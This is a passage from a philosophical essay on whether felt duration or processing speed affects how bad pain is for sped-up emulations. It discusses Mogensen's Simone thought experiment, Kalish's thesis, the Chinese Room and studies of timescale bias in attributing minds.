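Schukraft also suggests distinguishing real differences in subjective time from illusory ones by asking whether the difference matters morally. This test can't support his conclusion, because anyone who applies it has already decided which differences matter.

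### The theory that compares thought with outside events

Since felt duration is hard to define, Mogensen asks what it might consist of and then whether that thing matters. He examines two theories and finds both plausible, perhaps for different cases. He argues that felt duration has no moral weight of its own under either theory.

Mogensen uses the name "cognitivist theory" for the view that an event feels long when an unusual amount of thinking fits between its beginning and its end. If everything slowed down, including our own minds, we presumably wouldn't notice, because we notice only a mismatch between the world's pace and our own. Arstila's account of why accidents seem to happen in slow motion is one version of the theory, and the philosopher Ian Phillips proposed another.

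Phillips seems to hold that we are directly aware of how much we are thinking. Arstila believes we notice it indirectly, for example from how often we can shift our attention or start a new action. Mogensen gives the example of a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, and who felt the car took five minutes to stop, although it took a few seconds.

According to Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, Arstila and Phillips argue that the brain processes information faster in danger, and possibly takes in more of what the senses supply. They reject the idea that the senses or memory record extra detail. Their theory also fits the tower experiment by Stetson and colleagues, which found no improvement in vision.

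Suppose two drivers have equally painful burns that each last three seconds by the clock. One driver thinks at her usual rate as her car skids, while the other has five times as many thoughts in the same period. Mogensen finds it intuitively obvious that the second burn is no worse merely because the driver's thoughts move faster relative to events on the road. He suspects that anyone who disagrees has been persuaded that felt duration is the speed of thought relative to outside events, and so gives that speed the importance they already attached to the phrase "felt duration".

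Mogensen allows that faster thinking could make a pain worse indirectly. The second driver has more opportunity to dread what is coming, and attention and catastrophic thoughts are known to affect how much pain hurts. But in that case the burn is worse because it is more intense, and he is asking about duration with intensity held fixed.

One might object that describing pain in terms of nerve cells also leaves us indifferent, yet we don't conclude that pain is unimportant. Mogensen answers that philosophers disagree about whether pain is nothing more than activity in nerve cells. The cognitivist theory describes felt duration in terms of conscious experience itself, so its defenders can't attribute our indifference to an impersonal description.

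His argument becomes stronger when we apply the theory to an emulation. In a sealed simulation, thoughts and surrounding events speed up together, so there is no mismatch and a pain feels no longer than usual. If the emulation is connected to a camera pointed at the street, its thoughts run faster than the traffic, so the pain feels longer. If felt duration on this theory determined how bad a pain is, unplugging the camera would make the pain less bad even if the pain itself did not change, which is hard to believe.

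### The theory that counts frames

Carla Merino-Rajme's theory is closer to what Schukraft needs. She holds that experience comes in separate frames, or "quanta", and that whatever happens in one frame feels as if it takes one unit of time. An event feels longer if it spans more frames. Von Baer's claim that we time the world by our own impressions was an early version of the idea.

Mogensen describes some evidence that experience is divided in this way. Under constant light, a spinning disk sometimes appears to turn backwards, as wheels do in films because the camera takes a series of separate pictures.

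In a 2020 experiment by Herzog and colleagues, viewers watched a stream of vertical lines, some of which were shifted sideways. Two opposite shifts cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds. With three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two cancelled but the last two did not, although they were closer together. This suggests that the brain combines information in blocks and starts afresh with each one. The psychologist White reviewed the evidence for such discrete frames and finds it unpersuasive.

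Suppose the theory is true and a human has ten frames a second. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have 10,000. If each frame of pain adds the same amount of badness, a second of pain is a thousand times as bad for the emulation as for the human.

Mogensen denies that we can simply count frames. Even if our own experience is divided into frames, a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and counting gives absurd results for it. If we treat each unbroken stretch of its consciousness as a single frame, then a stretch spent entirely in pain would be no worse if it lasted eight hours than if it lasted one second.

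He therefore looks for a reason why dividing the same pain into more frames should make it worse, and finds two candidates. Finer frames might reveal peaks in a pain that coarser frames average out, and some philosophers believe that badness rises faster than intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain alternates evenly between 2 and 8. Coarse frames show a steady 5, with a badness of 25, while fine frames show both levels, with an average badness of 34, which is 36% worse. But a pain that really is steady at 5 has a badness of 25 however finely the mind divides it. The explanation also assumes that coarse frames average the pain, which Mogensen calls pure conjecture.

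His other candidate is that consciousness switches off between frames. In that case, bringing frames of pain closer together would fill more of each minute with pain, which would clearly be worse, but only up to a point.

### The limit on denser moments of pain

Let each frame of pain last x milliseconds, and each unconscious gap y milliseconds. Pain then fills this fraction of the time:

x / (x + y)

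If the frames come k times as often, but each still lasts x milliseconds, pain fills k times as much of the time:

kx / (x + y)

This fraction can't exceed 1, because pain can't fill more than all of the time. It reaches 1 when no gaps remain, which happens at k = (x + y) / x = 1 + y/x. This value of k is Mogensen's limit on how many times worse denser frames can make a pain of fixed intensity and clock duration.

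Nobody knows the real values of x and y. The examples below assume ten frames a second, so one frame and one gap add up to 100 milliseconds.

| Length of a frame (x) | Length of a gap (y) | Share of time that contains pain | Limit (1 + y/x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ms | 10 ms | 90% | 1.11 times worse |
| 50 ms | 50 ms | 50% | 2 times worse |
| 10 ms | 90 ms | 10% | 10 times worse |
| 1 ms | 99 ms | 1% | 100 times worse |
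| 0.0001 ms | 99.9999 ms | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 times worse |

For a pain to become a million times worse in this way, human beings would ordinarily have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives, and no one has a reason to believe that they are. A person who is awake for 16 hours would be conscious for about 0.06 seconds, and a life of 80 years would contain 28 minutes of experience. Each conscious frame would last a ten-millionth of a second. The fastest neurons that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention fire a thousand times a second, so ten thousand frames would fit between one firing and the next.

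Even the modest limits assume that frames last just as long when they come more often. Mogensen knows of no evidence for that, and there is good reason to expect an emulation's frames to get shorter. Running a program a thousand times faster shortens every step, including the steps that produce the frames and the steps between them. A human with 50-millisecond frames and 50-millisecond gaps is in pain for half of each minute. If conscious frames last as long as the processing that produces them, the emulation has frames and gaps of 0.05 milliseconds. It is also in pain for half of each minute, so the speed-up has not made its minute of pain any worse.

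Under this explanation, a pain is worse when it fills more clock time. As Mogensen points out, that is a reason to measure pain by its objective duration, minus the gaps.

He doesn't claim to have refuted every theory of felt duration, and he challenges those who think felt duration matters morally to produce a better theory. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could decline the challenge, because their principle is about processing time and doesn't require time to feel slow to an emulation. But they would then need another reason to think that a thousand times as much processing makes a pain a thousand times as bad. Many people think they can find one by imagining the life of a woman called Simone replayed at different speeds.

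## Testing the moral argument with one life run at different speeds

In Mogensen's story, researchers have a complete record of the activity in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. After she dies, they use it to simulate her whole life on a computer several times. Every run carries out the same computations in the same order, but the researchers change the computer's speed each time, so that one run takes decades and another takes less than an hour.

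If substrate neutrality is true and the record is detailed enough, each run should create a new person who has exactly the experiences Simone had. The record includes the signals from her eyes and ears, so her surroundings seem to move at the same speed in every run.

Suppose that Simone lived for 80 years and once had toothache for a whole day (both figures are invented).

| Speed-up factor | Clock time for the whole life | Clock time for the toothache | Processing time for the toothache |
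|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 160 years | 2 days | 1 day |
| 1 | 80 years | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 86 seconds | 1 day |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 0.09 seconds | 1 day |

Many people find it natural to say that the toothache is equally bad in every run. Mogensen asks only about what he calls the "phenomenal component" of lifetime welfare, the part that depends on how Simone's experiences feel. Someone who thinks a simulated marriage is worth less than a real one can still agree that the two feel equally good.

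The argument from Simone to felt duration goes like this:

1. Every run carries out the same computations, so it produces the same experiences, and they feel the same from the inside.
2. The phenomenal component of lifetime welfare is therefore the same in every run.
3. Simone's pleasures and pains take up very different amounts of clock time in different runs, so clock time can't be the right measure of their length.
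4. Their felt duration is the same in every run.
5. Equal welfare is best explained by supposing that felt duration is the right measure.

Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that the conclusion is plausible if welfare is equal across the runs, but he denies that we should believe it is equal. He could also have questioned the conclusion, because processing time is also the same in every run and explains equal welfare just as well as felt duration does.

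Anyone who borrows the story should also make clear that the computer computes each state of Simone's brain from the one before. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, repeats a comparison with a videotape, which can go through the same sequence of states as a person's life without computing anything. A reader who pictures the researchers playing back a recording may doubt that anyone is conscious in any of the runs, for reasons unrelated to speed.

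### Pairing the moments of two experiences

One reason to think that welfare is equal across the runs is that Simone couldn't tell them apart. On this view, if two experiences are subjectively indistinguishable, they must be equally good or bad for whoever has them.

Mogensen first asks what "subjectively indistinguishable" means. A good definition has to compare two experiences moment by moment, not only as the subject remembers them at the end. Otherwise, six minutes of pain might count as indistinguishable from one minute of pain that comes with false memories of five earlier minutes of pain, even though the single minute is clearly less bad. These experiences match only in the last minute, and before that the subject could easily tell which one she was having.

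His definition is roughly this. Two experiences are subjectively indistinguishable if, at every moment of either one, the subject can't know from how things feel at that moment that her experience has some feature which the other lacks at the corresponding moment. (Some philosophers deny that people can always know what they are currently feeling, even when they are in pain. Mogensen sets that dispute aside.)

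The definition needs a rule for deciding which moments correspond, and Mogensen considers three.

The first rule pairs moments that come the same amount of clock time after each experience begins. Ten minutes in, the original Simone is a newborn, while the copy running a million times faster is 19 years old. Their experiences are easy to tell apart, so the argument for equal welfare fails. A defender of the argument can fairly object that this rule assumes clock time is what matters.

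The second rule pairs moments when Simone is at the same point in her life as she experiences it. Under this rule all the runs match, but Mogensen replies that the rule assumes subjective time is what counts.

The third rule is meant to avoid both assumptions. Under this rule, two experiences are indistinguishable if there is some way to pair their moments one to one so that the subject can't tell the paired moments apart. Simone's runs pass this test, but so do some pains that are clearly not equally bad, which is a problem for the defender.

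Imagine a mind that exists for exactly one second and is in pain throughout. The pain never varies, and the mind has no memory beyond the few milliseconds it needs to experience anything at all. Now imagine the same mind with the same constant pain for two seconds. Let t be a moment in the shorter pain, and pair it with the moment f(t) in the longer one, where

f(t) = 2t

| Moment in the one-second pain (t) | Paired moment in the two-second pain (2t) |
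|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 s |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 1 s |
| 0.9 s | 1.8 s |
| 1 s | 2 s |

Every moment of each pain has exactly one partner in the other, and the pairing keeps them in order. Because the pain is uniform, nothing distinguishes any moment from its partner. The lack of memory matters because a mind with a normal memory might notice at 1.8 seconds that it had been suffering for longer than a second. So the two pains are subjectively indistinguishable under the third rule. But the two-second pain is surely worse, because it feels the same at every moment as the one-second pain and lasts twice as long. Mogensen concludes that subjectively indistinguishable experiences need not be equally good or bad.

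The example works only if experience is continuous. If the mind had ten separate frames of experience per second, the shorter pain would contain ten frames and the longer one twenty, so their frames could not be paired one to one. Simone's runs would still match, since each has the same number of frames. A defender who believes in frames could therefore accept that the two-second pain is worse and that Simone's runs are equal. But that defender would then have to say how bad a pain would be for a mind without frames, which is the difficulty Mogensen raised against counting frames.

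### What a Turing machine leaves out

The other reason to think welfare is equal is that every run performs the same computation, which Mogensen calls computational equivalence. This argument relies on a particular view of what computation is.

A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Its computation is a sequence of configurations, each following from the one before. The model doesn't specify how long each step takes. If a mind is just this kind of computation, it seems that the time a run takes can't affect the mind or how good its life feels.

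Mogensen thinks this argument treats a known limitation of the model as a discovery about minds. Some critics of the computational theory of mind, such as Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port, object that thinking happens in real time, so a model without time can't fully describe it. Defenders of the theory generally respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation, not by claiming that timing is irrelevant. Conscious experience also happens in time, so Mogensen expects a timeless model of it to be incomplete, and an incomplete model can't show that what it omits doesn't matter. The London Underground map, for example, leaves out the distances between stations, but that doesn't mean distance has no effect on how tiring it is to walk between them.

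Campero and colleagues discuss a more radical way of bringing time back into the definition of computation. Some philosophers, in work on real-time computing, propose that correct timing is part of what makes something the computation it is. For example, a car's airbag controller has failed if it gives the right answer a second late. Campero and colleagues think this proposal conflicts with the wording of some definitions of the computational theory but not with the theory's spirit.

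It is less clear that the proposal affects Simone. An airbag is late relative to a crash outside the computer, but the researchers speed up every part of Simone's simulation by the same amount, so each signal still arrives at the right moment relative to the others. Someone who says that the fast run performs a different computation would have to believe that a mind needs to run at a particular rate by an outside clock.

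### Two brains and one double-speed hour

No published reply to Mogensen's simulation argument seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The most direct replies come from online discussions, some of which were about the 2023 working paper. Other relevant arguments are older than the paper itself.

Michael St. Jules, who has written about animal minds, tried to save the argument by restating it without the Turing machine. He described two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. In the faster brain, signals travel twice as fast and the gaps between neuron firings are half as long. St. Jules thought that any plausible theory of consciousness and value should give the two brains' experiences the same hedonistic value, meaning the same total of pleasure and pain.

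Mogensen answered that the objection applies to any timeless model of the mind, whether or not it is a model of computation. St. Jules asked which specific observations about consciousness such a model fails to explain. Mogensen offered only one, that experience unfolds in time, which St. Jules had already said did not seem important to him.

This answer doesn't fully address St. Jules's example. He describes the timing of both brains in detail before judging that the difference doesn't matter, so he isn't relying on a model that leaves time out. But his judgement nearly repeats the Simone intuition, with living brains in place of computers. The change is still useful for testing the intuition, because it shows that the intuition doesn't depend on doubts or hopes about digital consciousness.

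St. Jules also thought that speed matters much less if welfare consists in getting what one wants. Two people might both want to marry, have children and see less suffering in the world. If one of them experiences the same years at twice the subjective rate, her wishes don't become twice as important, so on this view her welfare doesn't simply double.

In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) uses a different double-speed case. You choose between two sessions of pain, equally intense and both an hour long by the clock. Just before one of them, someone doubles the rate of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be, in some sense, exactly like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee says the common-sense choice is the ordinary session.

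Comparing Lee's case with Simone's is a good way to check whether someone's intuitions are consistent. Here, A is an hour of pain at normal speed, B is an hour at double speed, and C is two hours at normal speed.

- B and C involve the same processing at different speeds, so anyone who thinks Simone's runs are equally good should say that B and C are equally bad.
- A and B last equally long by the clock, so anyone who thinks clock time is the right measure should say that A and B are equally bad.
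- Nobody can accept both, because A and C would then be equally bad, and two ordinary hours of pain are plainly worse than one.

A reader who feels that Simone's speed makes no difference therefore has to either accept that the double-speed hour is worse than the ordinary one or give up that intuition.

Lee argues that an experience has no felt duration of its own, and he doesn't take his own example as proof that it does. He thinks the nearest thing to felt duration is how long the experience seems afterwards. Part of his evidence comes from an illusion in which an unusual item in a series seems to last longer than the others. If the whole stream of consciousness stretched, an unusual sound should also make a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly, but experiments found that it doesn't. Lee admits that his view makes it hard to say how much pain an episode contains,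 and that it may mean giving up some very plausible ideas about measuring pleasure and pain.

### Counting the steps of a computation

More than a decade before Mogensen's paper, members of an online forum for utilitarians discussed a way to avoid relying on felt duration. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, opened the discussion with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mug story. In March 2012, Pablo Stafforini suggested that a hedonistic utilitarian should care only about which computation takes place, not about its speed. On this view, a faster computer would produce the same amount of pain in less time. Tomasik agreed, writing that if a happiness algorithm takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly they run.

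Stafforini also said that changing the computer's speed would change the experience's "subjective duration". In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's sense of the phrase, subjective duration would stay the same and only the clock duration would change, because the same program does the same amount of processing at any speed. With that correction, his proposal and their principle imply the same thing about Simone.

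The proposal raises the question of what counts as a step. Campero and colleagues point out that two programs can produce the same result by different methods, such as two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort may need almost 500,000 comparisons to put a thousand names in order, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. If a programmer replaced an efficient routine in an emulation with a wasteful one, and the simulated brain activity stayed the same, the emulation's toothache would surely not become fifty times worse.

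Some researchers have estimated how many digital minds there could be by counting basic computations, which avoids having to decide where one mind ends and another begins. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that they then need some sense of what the numbers mean.

Adding hardware also complicates the argument. A forum member called DanielLC thought that a brain with twice as many neurons, all firing as often as before, would produce twice as much welfare. Tomasik replied that extra processing counts only if it adds to conscious feelings of good or bad, which probably involve a small part of the brain. In 2013 he looked at theoretical estimates of how often neurons fire in different mammals. The average was 6.18 times a second for a mouse and 1.68 for a human, so weighting welfare by firing rate would give a mouse 3.7 times the weight of a human. Tomasik asked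 whether average firing rate was a good guide to the rate of experience.

For an emulation, we can avoid most of these problems by counting seconds of simulated brain activity, which is what processing time measures, instead of machine operations. A second of Simone's toothache is then a second's worth of activity in her brain, however many instructions the computer uses to produce it and however long it takes. This works because the unit is based on the original brain, so it doesn't tell us how to compare Simone with a digital mind of some other design.

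### How much wellbeing happens to someone

Devin Kalish's thesis, *The subject in subjective time*, replies to the working-paper version of Mogensen's argument and tries to explain why faster minds should count for more per second. Kalish distinguishes two views of wellbeing. On the "container view", wellbeing is what matters, and people are the places where we find it. On the "subject view", people matter first, and wellbeing matters because it is good for them.

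The container view leads naturally to adding up wellbeing over clock time. If E(t) is how good or bad someone's experience is at clock time t, the total is

∫ E(t) dt

On the subject view, Kalish suggests, we should ask how much of the subject each bit of wellbeing happens to. Let T(t) be how much of the subject's stream of thought has gone by at clock time t, so that T′(t) is the rate at which it is going by. The total is then

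∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

When a mind runs at a steady speed-up factor k, T′(t) is k. Suppose Simone's toothache has a constant badness of 5 and lasts 24 hours at normal speed. At factor k it lasts 24/k hours by the clock. The first formula gives a total of 5 × 24/k, which is 120 at normal speed and 0.12 at a thousand times normal speed. The second gives 5 × k × 24/k, which is 120 at any speed.

The second formula fits the intuition about Simone perfectly, but only because it multiplies by the speed-up factor, and that step needs a separate argument. Kalish offers an analogy with how we measure other events in the brain. Suppose a process in Simone's brain uses up a certain number of hormone molecules. If we slow her brain down, the process takes longer but uses the same number. If we counted the molecules in use at every moment and added up the counts, we would get a larger total for the slower brain,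 but this would seem an odd way to measure how much hormone the process used. Kalish asks why we should measure experience that way.

The question is fair, but some quantities do grow with clock time. A lamp that burns for two hours gives off twice as much light as an identical lamp that burns for one. We can't tell whether pain is more like the hormone or the lamp without already knowing whether a slower pain contains more pain.

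Kalish also uses an arcade game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives through a whole life in a few minutes. The thesis compares three versions:

- The game speeds up the player's brain, and she lives through decades.
- She plays for a few minutes at normal speed.
- She plays for a few minutes at normal speed, but with false memories of decades.

The sped-up life seems to matter far more than the others. But by the clock it contains no more experience than the normal game, and the player wakes from it feeling exactly as she would with the false memories. Kalish found it hard to explain what makes it special. Even so, Kalish would not swap one second of agony for half a second in which the victim lives through a million subjective years of it. If clock time were the right measure, the half-second would be preferable.

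When Kalish put the subject view to Mogensen, Mogensen asked why we should identify ourselves with our stream of thoughts and not with our feelings. If we are our feelings, the speed of our thoughts doesn't obviously affect how much pain happens to us. Kalish found this quite credible and listed further problems, including whether there is a lasting subject at all, and whether the part of the mind that sets the pace of consciousness is also the part that makes time seem slow. Kalish doesn't claim in the thesis to have solved them.

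### Relativity and the sufferer's own clock

The intuition about Simone involves a conflict between clock time and subjective time. Some people think physics has already ruled out clock time as a measure of suffering, an objection DanielLC raised in the 2011 discussion. Observers in relative motion can disagree about how long a pain lasted, so if clock time measures how much someone suffers, the amount of suffering seems to depend on the observer.

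Suppose an astronaut has a headache that lasts an hour by her own watch while her ship passes Earth at 87% of the speed of light. Observers on Earth measure the headache as lasting about two hours, and both measurements are correct.

Mogensen's answer is the clock that travels with the sufferer, which shows what physicists call proper time. For a ship moving at a steady speed v, the proper time τ is related to the time t that the observers on Earth measure by

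τ = t √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 87% of c, the square root is about a half, so the observers turn their two hours into one hour of proper time. Every other observer who does the equivalent calculation gets the same answer. Relativity therefore gives no reason to stop measuring pain by the clock, provided that it is the right clock.

Kalish argues that proper time doesn't depend on anything in the sufferer's mind, since a stone in the sufferer's pocket has a proper time as well. This is a reply to the worry that proper time is just subjective time under another name because it belongs to the sufferer's own point of view.

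Relativity doesn't support the other side either, because the astronaut's headache lasts an hour in both proper time and processing time. The two measures differ only when a mind's speed changes relative to a clock beside it, as it does in Simone's case. Tomasik told DanielLC much the same thing, that the difference between a fast AI and a human has nothing to do with relativity. He still believed that only subjective time matters, because time is relevant only for what a brain can do in it.

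### An assessment: counting processing instead of appealing to indistinguishability

None of these writers gives the following assessment, although Stafforini and Tomasik come close to the position it considers. A defender of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle can accept everything Mogensen says about subjective indistinguishability. She can agree that the two-second pain is worse and attribute the difference to the amount of processing. If both minds run at the same speed, the one in pain for two seconds does twice as much processing during its pain, so under her principle its pain is twice as bad.

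The example would count against her only if the two-second mind were the one-second mind running at half speed. The two pains would then involve equal amounts of processing, so she would have to call them equally bad. But once we add this detail, it is no longer obvious that the longer pain is worse, and we are back to asking whether Simone's toothache is worse in the slow run.

Her principle would count a pain without any processing as nothing, however long it lasted. A constant pain in an ordinary brain still counts, because neurons keep firing even when the experience doesn't change. The problem arises if a completely frozen brain state could be a pain by itself. She can deny that frozen states are experiences, as many people who think of the mind as a process will, but this adds another assumption to the argument.

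Mogensen's case against felt duration doesn't directly challenge her principle, because the principle relies on neither of the theories he criticises. His objection to the argument from Turing machines removes one reason she might have given for the principle, but the principle could still be true.

His method is a bigger threat. He describes in plain terms what felt duration might consist of and asks whether we still care about it. We can do the same with processing time by asking whether a pain is worse because more brain activity takes place during each second of it. People who imagine the extra activity as extra pain will say yes, while people who imagine the same pain on faster machinery will say no. Neither picture is obviously right. If the defender then appeals to Simone, she is using the intuition that welfare is equal across the runs to support a principle that few people would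 accept unless they already shared that intuition. Her position is consistent, but the story gives a doubter little reason to adopt it.

Pauses pose a problem for measuring pain by clock time. Campero and colleagues quote a puzzle from earlier work by one of them, about a computer that someone pauses in the middle of an experience and leaves for 1,000 years. Suppose the experience is Simone's toothache. It would be absurd to say that the pause adds a thousand years of pain, so anyone who measures pain by the clock will want to say that she feels nothing until the computer restarts. But a slow run may consist of the same quick steps as a fast one, with the computer idle in between. If one long pause adds no pain, a billion tiny pauses shouldn't either, so a run that is slow for this reason contains no more pain than a fast one. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that someone might reject the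 assumption that the experiences take up different amounts of clock time.

A defender of clock time can reply that a computer might instead be slow because each step takes longer, rather than because it pauses. But then Simone's welfare depends on why her computer is slow, even though every run goes through the same states in the same order. Counting processing avoids this result, which is probably the best argument for the principle.

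Mogensen thinks clock time is a more plausible measure than it first appears, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is the right one, and he gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally. He has suggested a 10 to 30% chance that animal species differ in subjective time in a morally relevant way, well below Schukraft's 70%, while warning that his views on the figure aren't very stable. Even at 10%, a mind that runs a million times faster than ours could make a large difference to an estimate of expected welfare.

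## Checking whether speed alone changes our judgement that something has a mind

Mogensen's story about Simone assumes that she is conscious in every run, however fast the computer is. Readers may accept that easily for a run at the pace of ordinary life, but not for one that takes a century to simulate a sneeze. If so, speed is influencing whether they think she has a mind, before they consider how bad the toothache is.

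### The Chinese Room and its missing clock

The man in Searle's Chinese Room answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching strings of characters. Searle stipulates that the answers become as good as a native speaker's, although the man still doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the same program would have nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

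Searle set the argument out in steps in Scientific American in January 1990:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they specify how to manipulate symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

The room is there to convince us of the third step. None of the steps mentions speed.

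The scene we picture does have a speed, though. Suppose the program needs ten billion steps to produce one reply (an invented figure, and probably a low one for a program that can hold a conversation). A man performing one step a second without sleeping would take 317 years to answer. Readers are more likely to picture someone who shuffles slips of paper and answers within a few minutes, but he could do that only with a tiny program, of a kind nobody credits with understanding. Dennett and Hofstadter, who counted speed among the features of the story that can be varied, complained that Searle's picture hid how enormous the program would have to be.

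The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Slowness also makes this reply harder to believe, since the room would take three centuries to produce a greeting. But if the reply seems implausible because of the delay, we have no argument against it yet.

### Thinking in time to act

Dennett came back to speed in "Fast Thinking", an essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. He argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is changing around it in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is inside. He allowed that perhaps only something built much like a brain would be fast enough.

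Searle thought speed was irrelevant. If following rules doesn't amount to understanding, doing it faster won't change that. In his 1984 Reith Lectures he said that his refutation didn't depend on the state of technology, since it rested on what a digital computer is.

They can both be right, because they are talking about different things. Dennett is talking about intelligence in a world with deadlines. A chess player who takes 300 years over a brilliant move loses on time, but she might do well at postal chess against an equally patient opponent. Whether she is fast enough depends on her surroundings. In a sealed simulation, the deadlines slow down along with the mind, so a simulated gazelle is as likely to escape a simulated lion on a slow computer as on a fast one.

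The claim that speed matters to consciousness is a separate one. Someone who reads a sentence slowly may still understand it well, and missing a deadline doesn't show that nobody was thinking. We would need a reason to think that experience itself depends on how fast things happen before we could draw a conclusion about consciousness from Dennett's point.

### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in the same issue of Scientific American. They thought that his third step assumed what he needed to prove, and they constructed a parallel argument about light:

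1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves aren't enough for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism aren't enough for light.

In the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, a critic could have defended the third step with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and waves a bar magnet up and down. Maxwell's theory implies that he is producing electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark.

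The man in the Churchlands' dark room waves his magnet too slowly to produce visible light. If he waves it twice a second, the electromagnetic waves are 150,000 kilometres long, and he would have to go about 275 trillion times faster to produce green light. The Churchlands anticipated a critic who says that frequency is irrelevant because, by Maxwell's account, the room already contains everything needed for light.

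The analogy can support two views of the Chinese Room. The slow magnet produces the same kind of waves as light, but we can't see them, so perhaps the slow room understands Chinese and we fail to notice. Or, if "light" means visible light, the slow magnet produces none, and perhaps a slow room has no understanding while a fast one would. The Churchlands don't have to choose, since on either view the dark room doesn't refute the theory that light is electromagnetic waves.

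If consciousness is like visible light, it may have an upper speed limit as well as a lower one. Green light at a million times its frequency would be a gamma ray, which is also invisible. Anyone who uses the luminous room to argue that running a system faster can give it a mind should explain why a fast emulation couldn't be too fast to have one.

Searle replied that the analogy fails because light has physical causes and effects, while symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. More speed wouldn't give them any. But a computer is a physical object as well, and its parts act on one another. Chalmers's argument about gradual neuron replacement implies that this pattern of causes is what consciousness depends on, and Searle's room doesn't refute that. (The Churchlands had their own doubts about conventional computer programs and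 expected more from machines with a brain-like parallel structure.)

### One program at three speeds

To see what speed contributes, suppose a single program emulates someone biting into a lemon in a sealed simulation, and one second of its activity takes 10¹⁵ steps. The figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows how many steps an emulation would need.

| Version | Clock time for one second of activity | What it tempts us to conclude | What has changed besides speed |
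|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk works through the program with pen and paper, one step a second | 32 million years | Nobody tastes anything. There is only a clerk and a mountain of paper. | The material, and a person now carries out every step |
| A computer runs it at human speed | 1 second | Somebody like us is tasting a lemon. | Nothing (this is the baseline) |
| The same computer runs it a million times faster | 1 microsecond | Either a superior being is at work, or it is over too soon for anyone to have tasted anything. | Nothing |

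The program is the same in all three versions. A functionalist who accepts that the computer is conscious at human speed has no obvious reason to deny this of the fast run, and would need a reason to deny it of the paper version. A theorist who thinks consciousness depends on biology will say that nobody tastes the lemon in any version.

Pen and paper is a poor test of speed, however, because it changes more than speed. The marks do nothing until the clerk reads them, so someone might accept that the computer has a mind but deny that the paper does because of this causal difference. They might also think that a clerk could copy a digital computer's work step by step but could only imitate the outputs of a brain, which may not work in steps at all. They could then doubt that the paper has a mind without doubting their own.

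Two more versions separate the effect of the material from the effect of speed. In one, an engineer slows the computer down to one step a second. In the other, the clerk drinks something like Wells's accelerator, gets fireproof paper, and completes 10¹⁵ steps a second. A reader who still thinks the slow computer is conscious, and still can't believe in the paper mind when the clerk is fast, was objecting to the paper. A reader who no longer thinks the computer is conscious once it is slow, and finds the paper mind more believable once the clerk is fast, was reacting to speed.

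An old finding might explain a reaction to speed. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people an object that moved up to another one, which then moved off, and they said that the first had launched the second. Spitz and colleagues (2018) recount in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* that when the objects moved much more slowly, observers saw no launch and described two independent movements. Perhaps a computation that takes clerks millions of years looks like unrelated marks for a similar reason, although Michotte's experiments involved moving shapes rather than computations.

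### Four studies of movement and mind

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) ran four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* to test Dennett's suggestion that people most readily see minds in things that move at about human pace.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 students and passers-by | 22 familiar things, including rocks, vines, sloths, wolves and hummingbirds | As participants rated them | Things seemed to have less mind the further their speed was from a human's |
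| 2 | 63 students | Films of robots, moving shapes and action figures, including a plastic Godzilla | Slow films at 0.07 to 0.45 times medium speed, fast ones at 2.5 to 8 times | Most mind at medium speed, least in the fast films |
| 3 | 49 students | Three people walking along a city street | About 0.5 to 0.7, 1.4, and 2.0 to 2.2 metres a second | Most mind at average speed, least in the slow walkers |
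| 4 | 94 students | A cartoon purple blob that eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle | The blob's speed stayed the same, while the people behind it moved at a third of their normal speed, at normal speed or at 3.3 times | Most mind when the people moved at the blob's pace |

In Study 1, participants marked a 115-millimetre line to show how much each thing appeared to have a mind. Humans scored 108, Venus flytraps 32, sunflowers 11 and rocks 6. The average correlation between a thing's mind score and its distance from human speed was between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of participants. Among the things with brains, a curve that rises and then falls fitted the scores much better than a straight line, and the animals' brain weight didn't predict their scores. But people know a lot about dogs and sloths besides their speed, so we can't conclude from this study that speed caused the differences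 in scores.

Study 2 avoided that problem by showing different people the same target at different speeds. Participants rated its consciousness, intentions, thinking and intelligence. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that very fast movement may have made the robots and figures look automated. But the fast films were also shorter, lasting three seconds on average compared with 88 for the slow ones, so viewers had far less time to notice signs of a mind.

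In Study 3 the walkers themselves moved at different speeds, and all the films ran at the same frame rate. Participants rated how competent, intelligent and smart each walker seemed and whether they appeared to have a mind. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at the first film each participant saw, so it didn't arise merely from comparing walkers.

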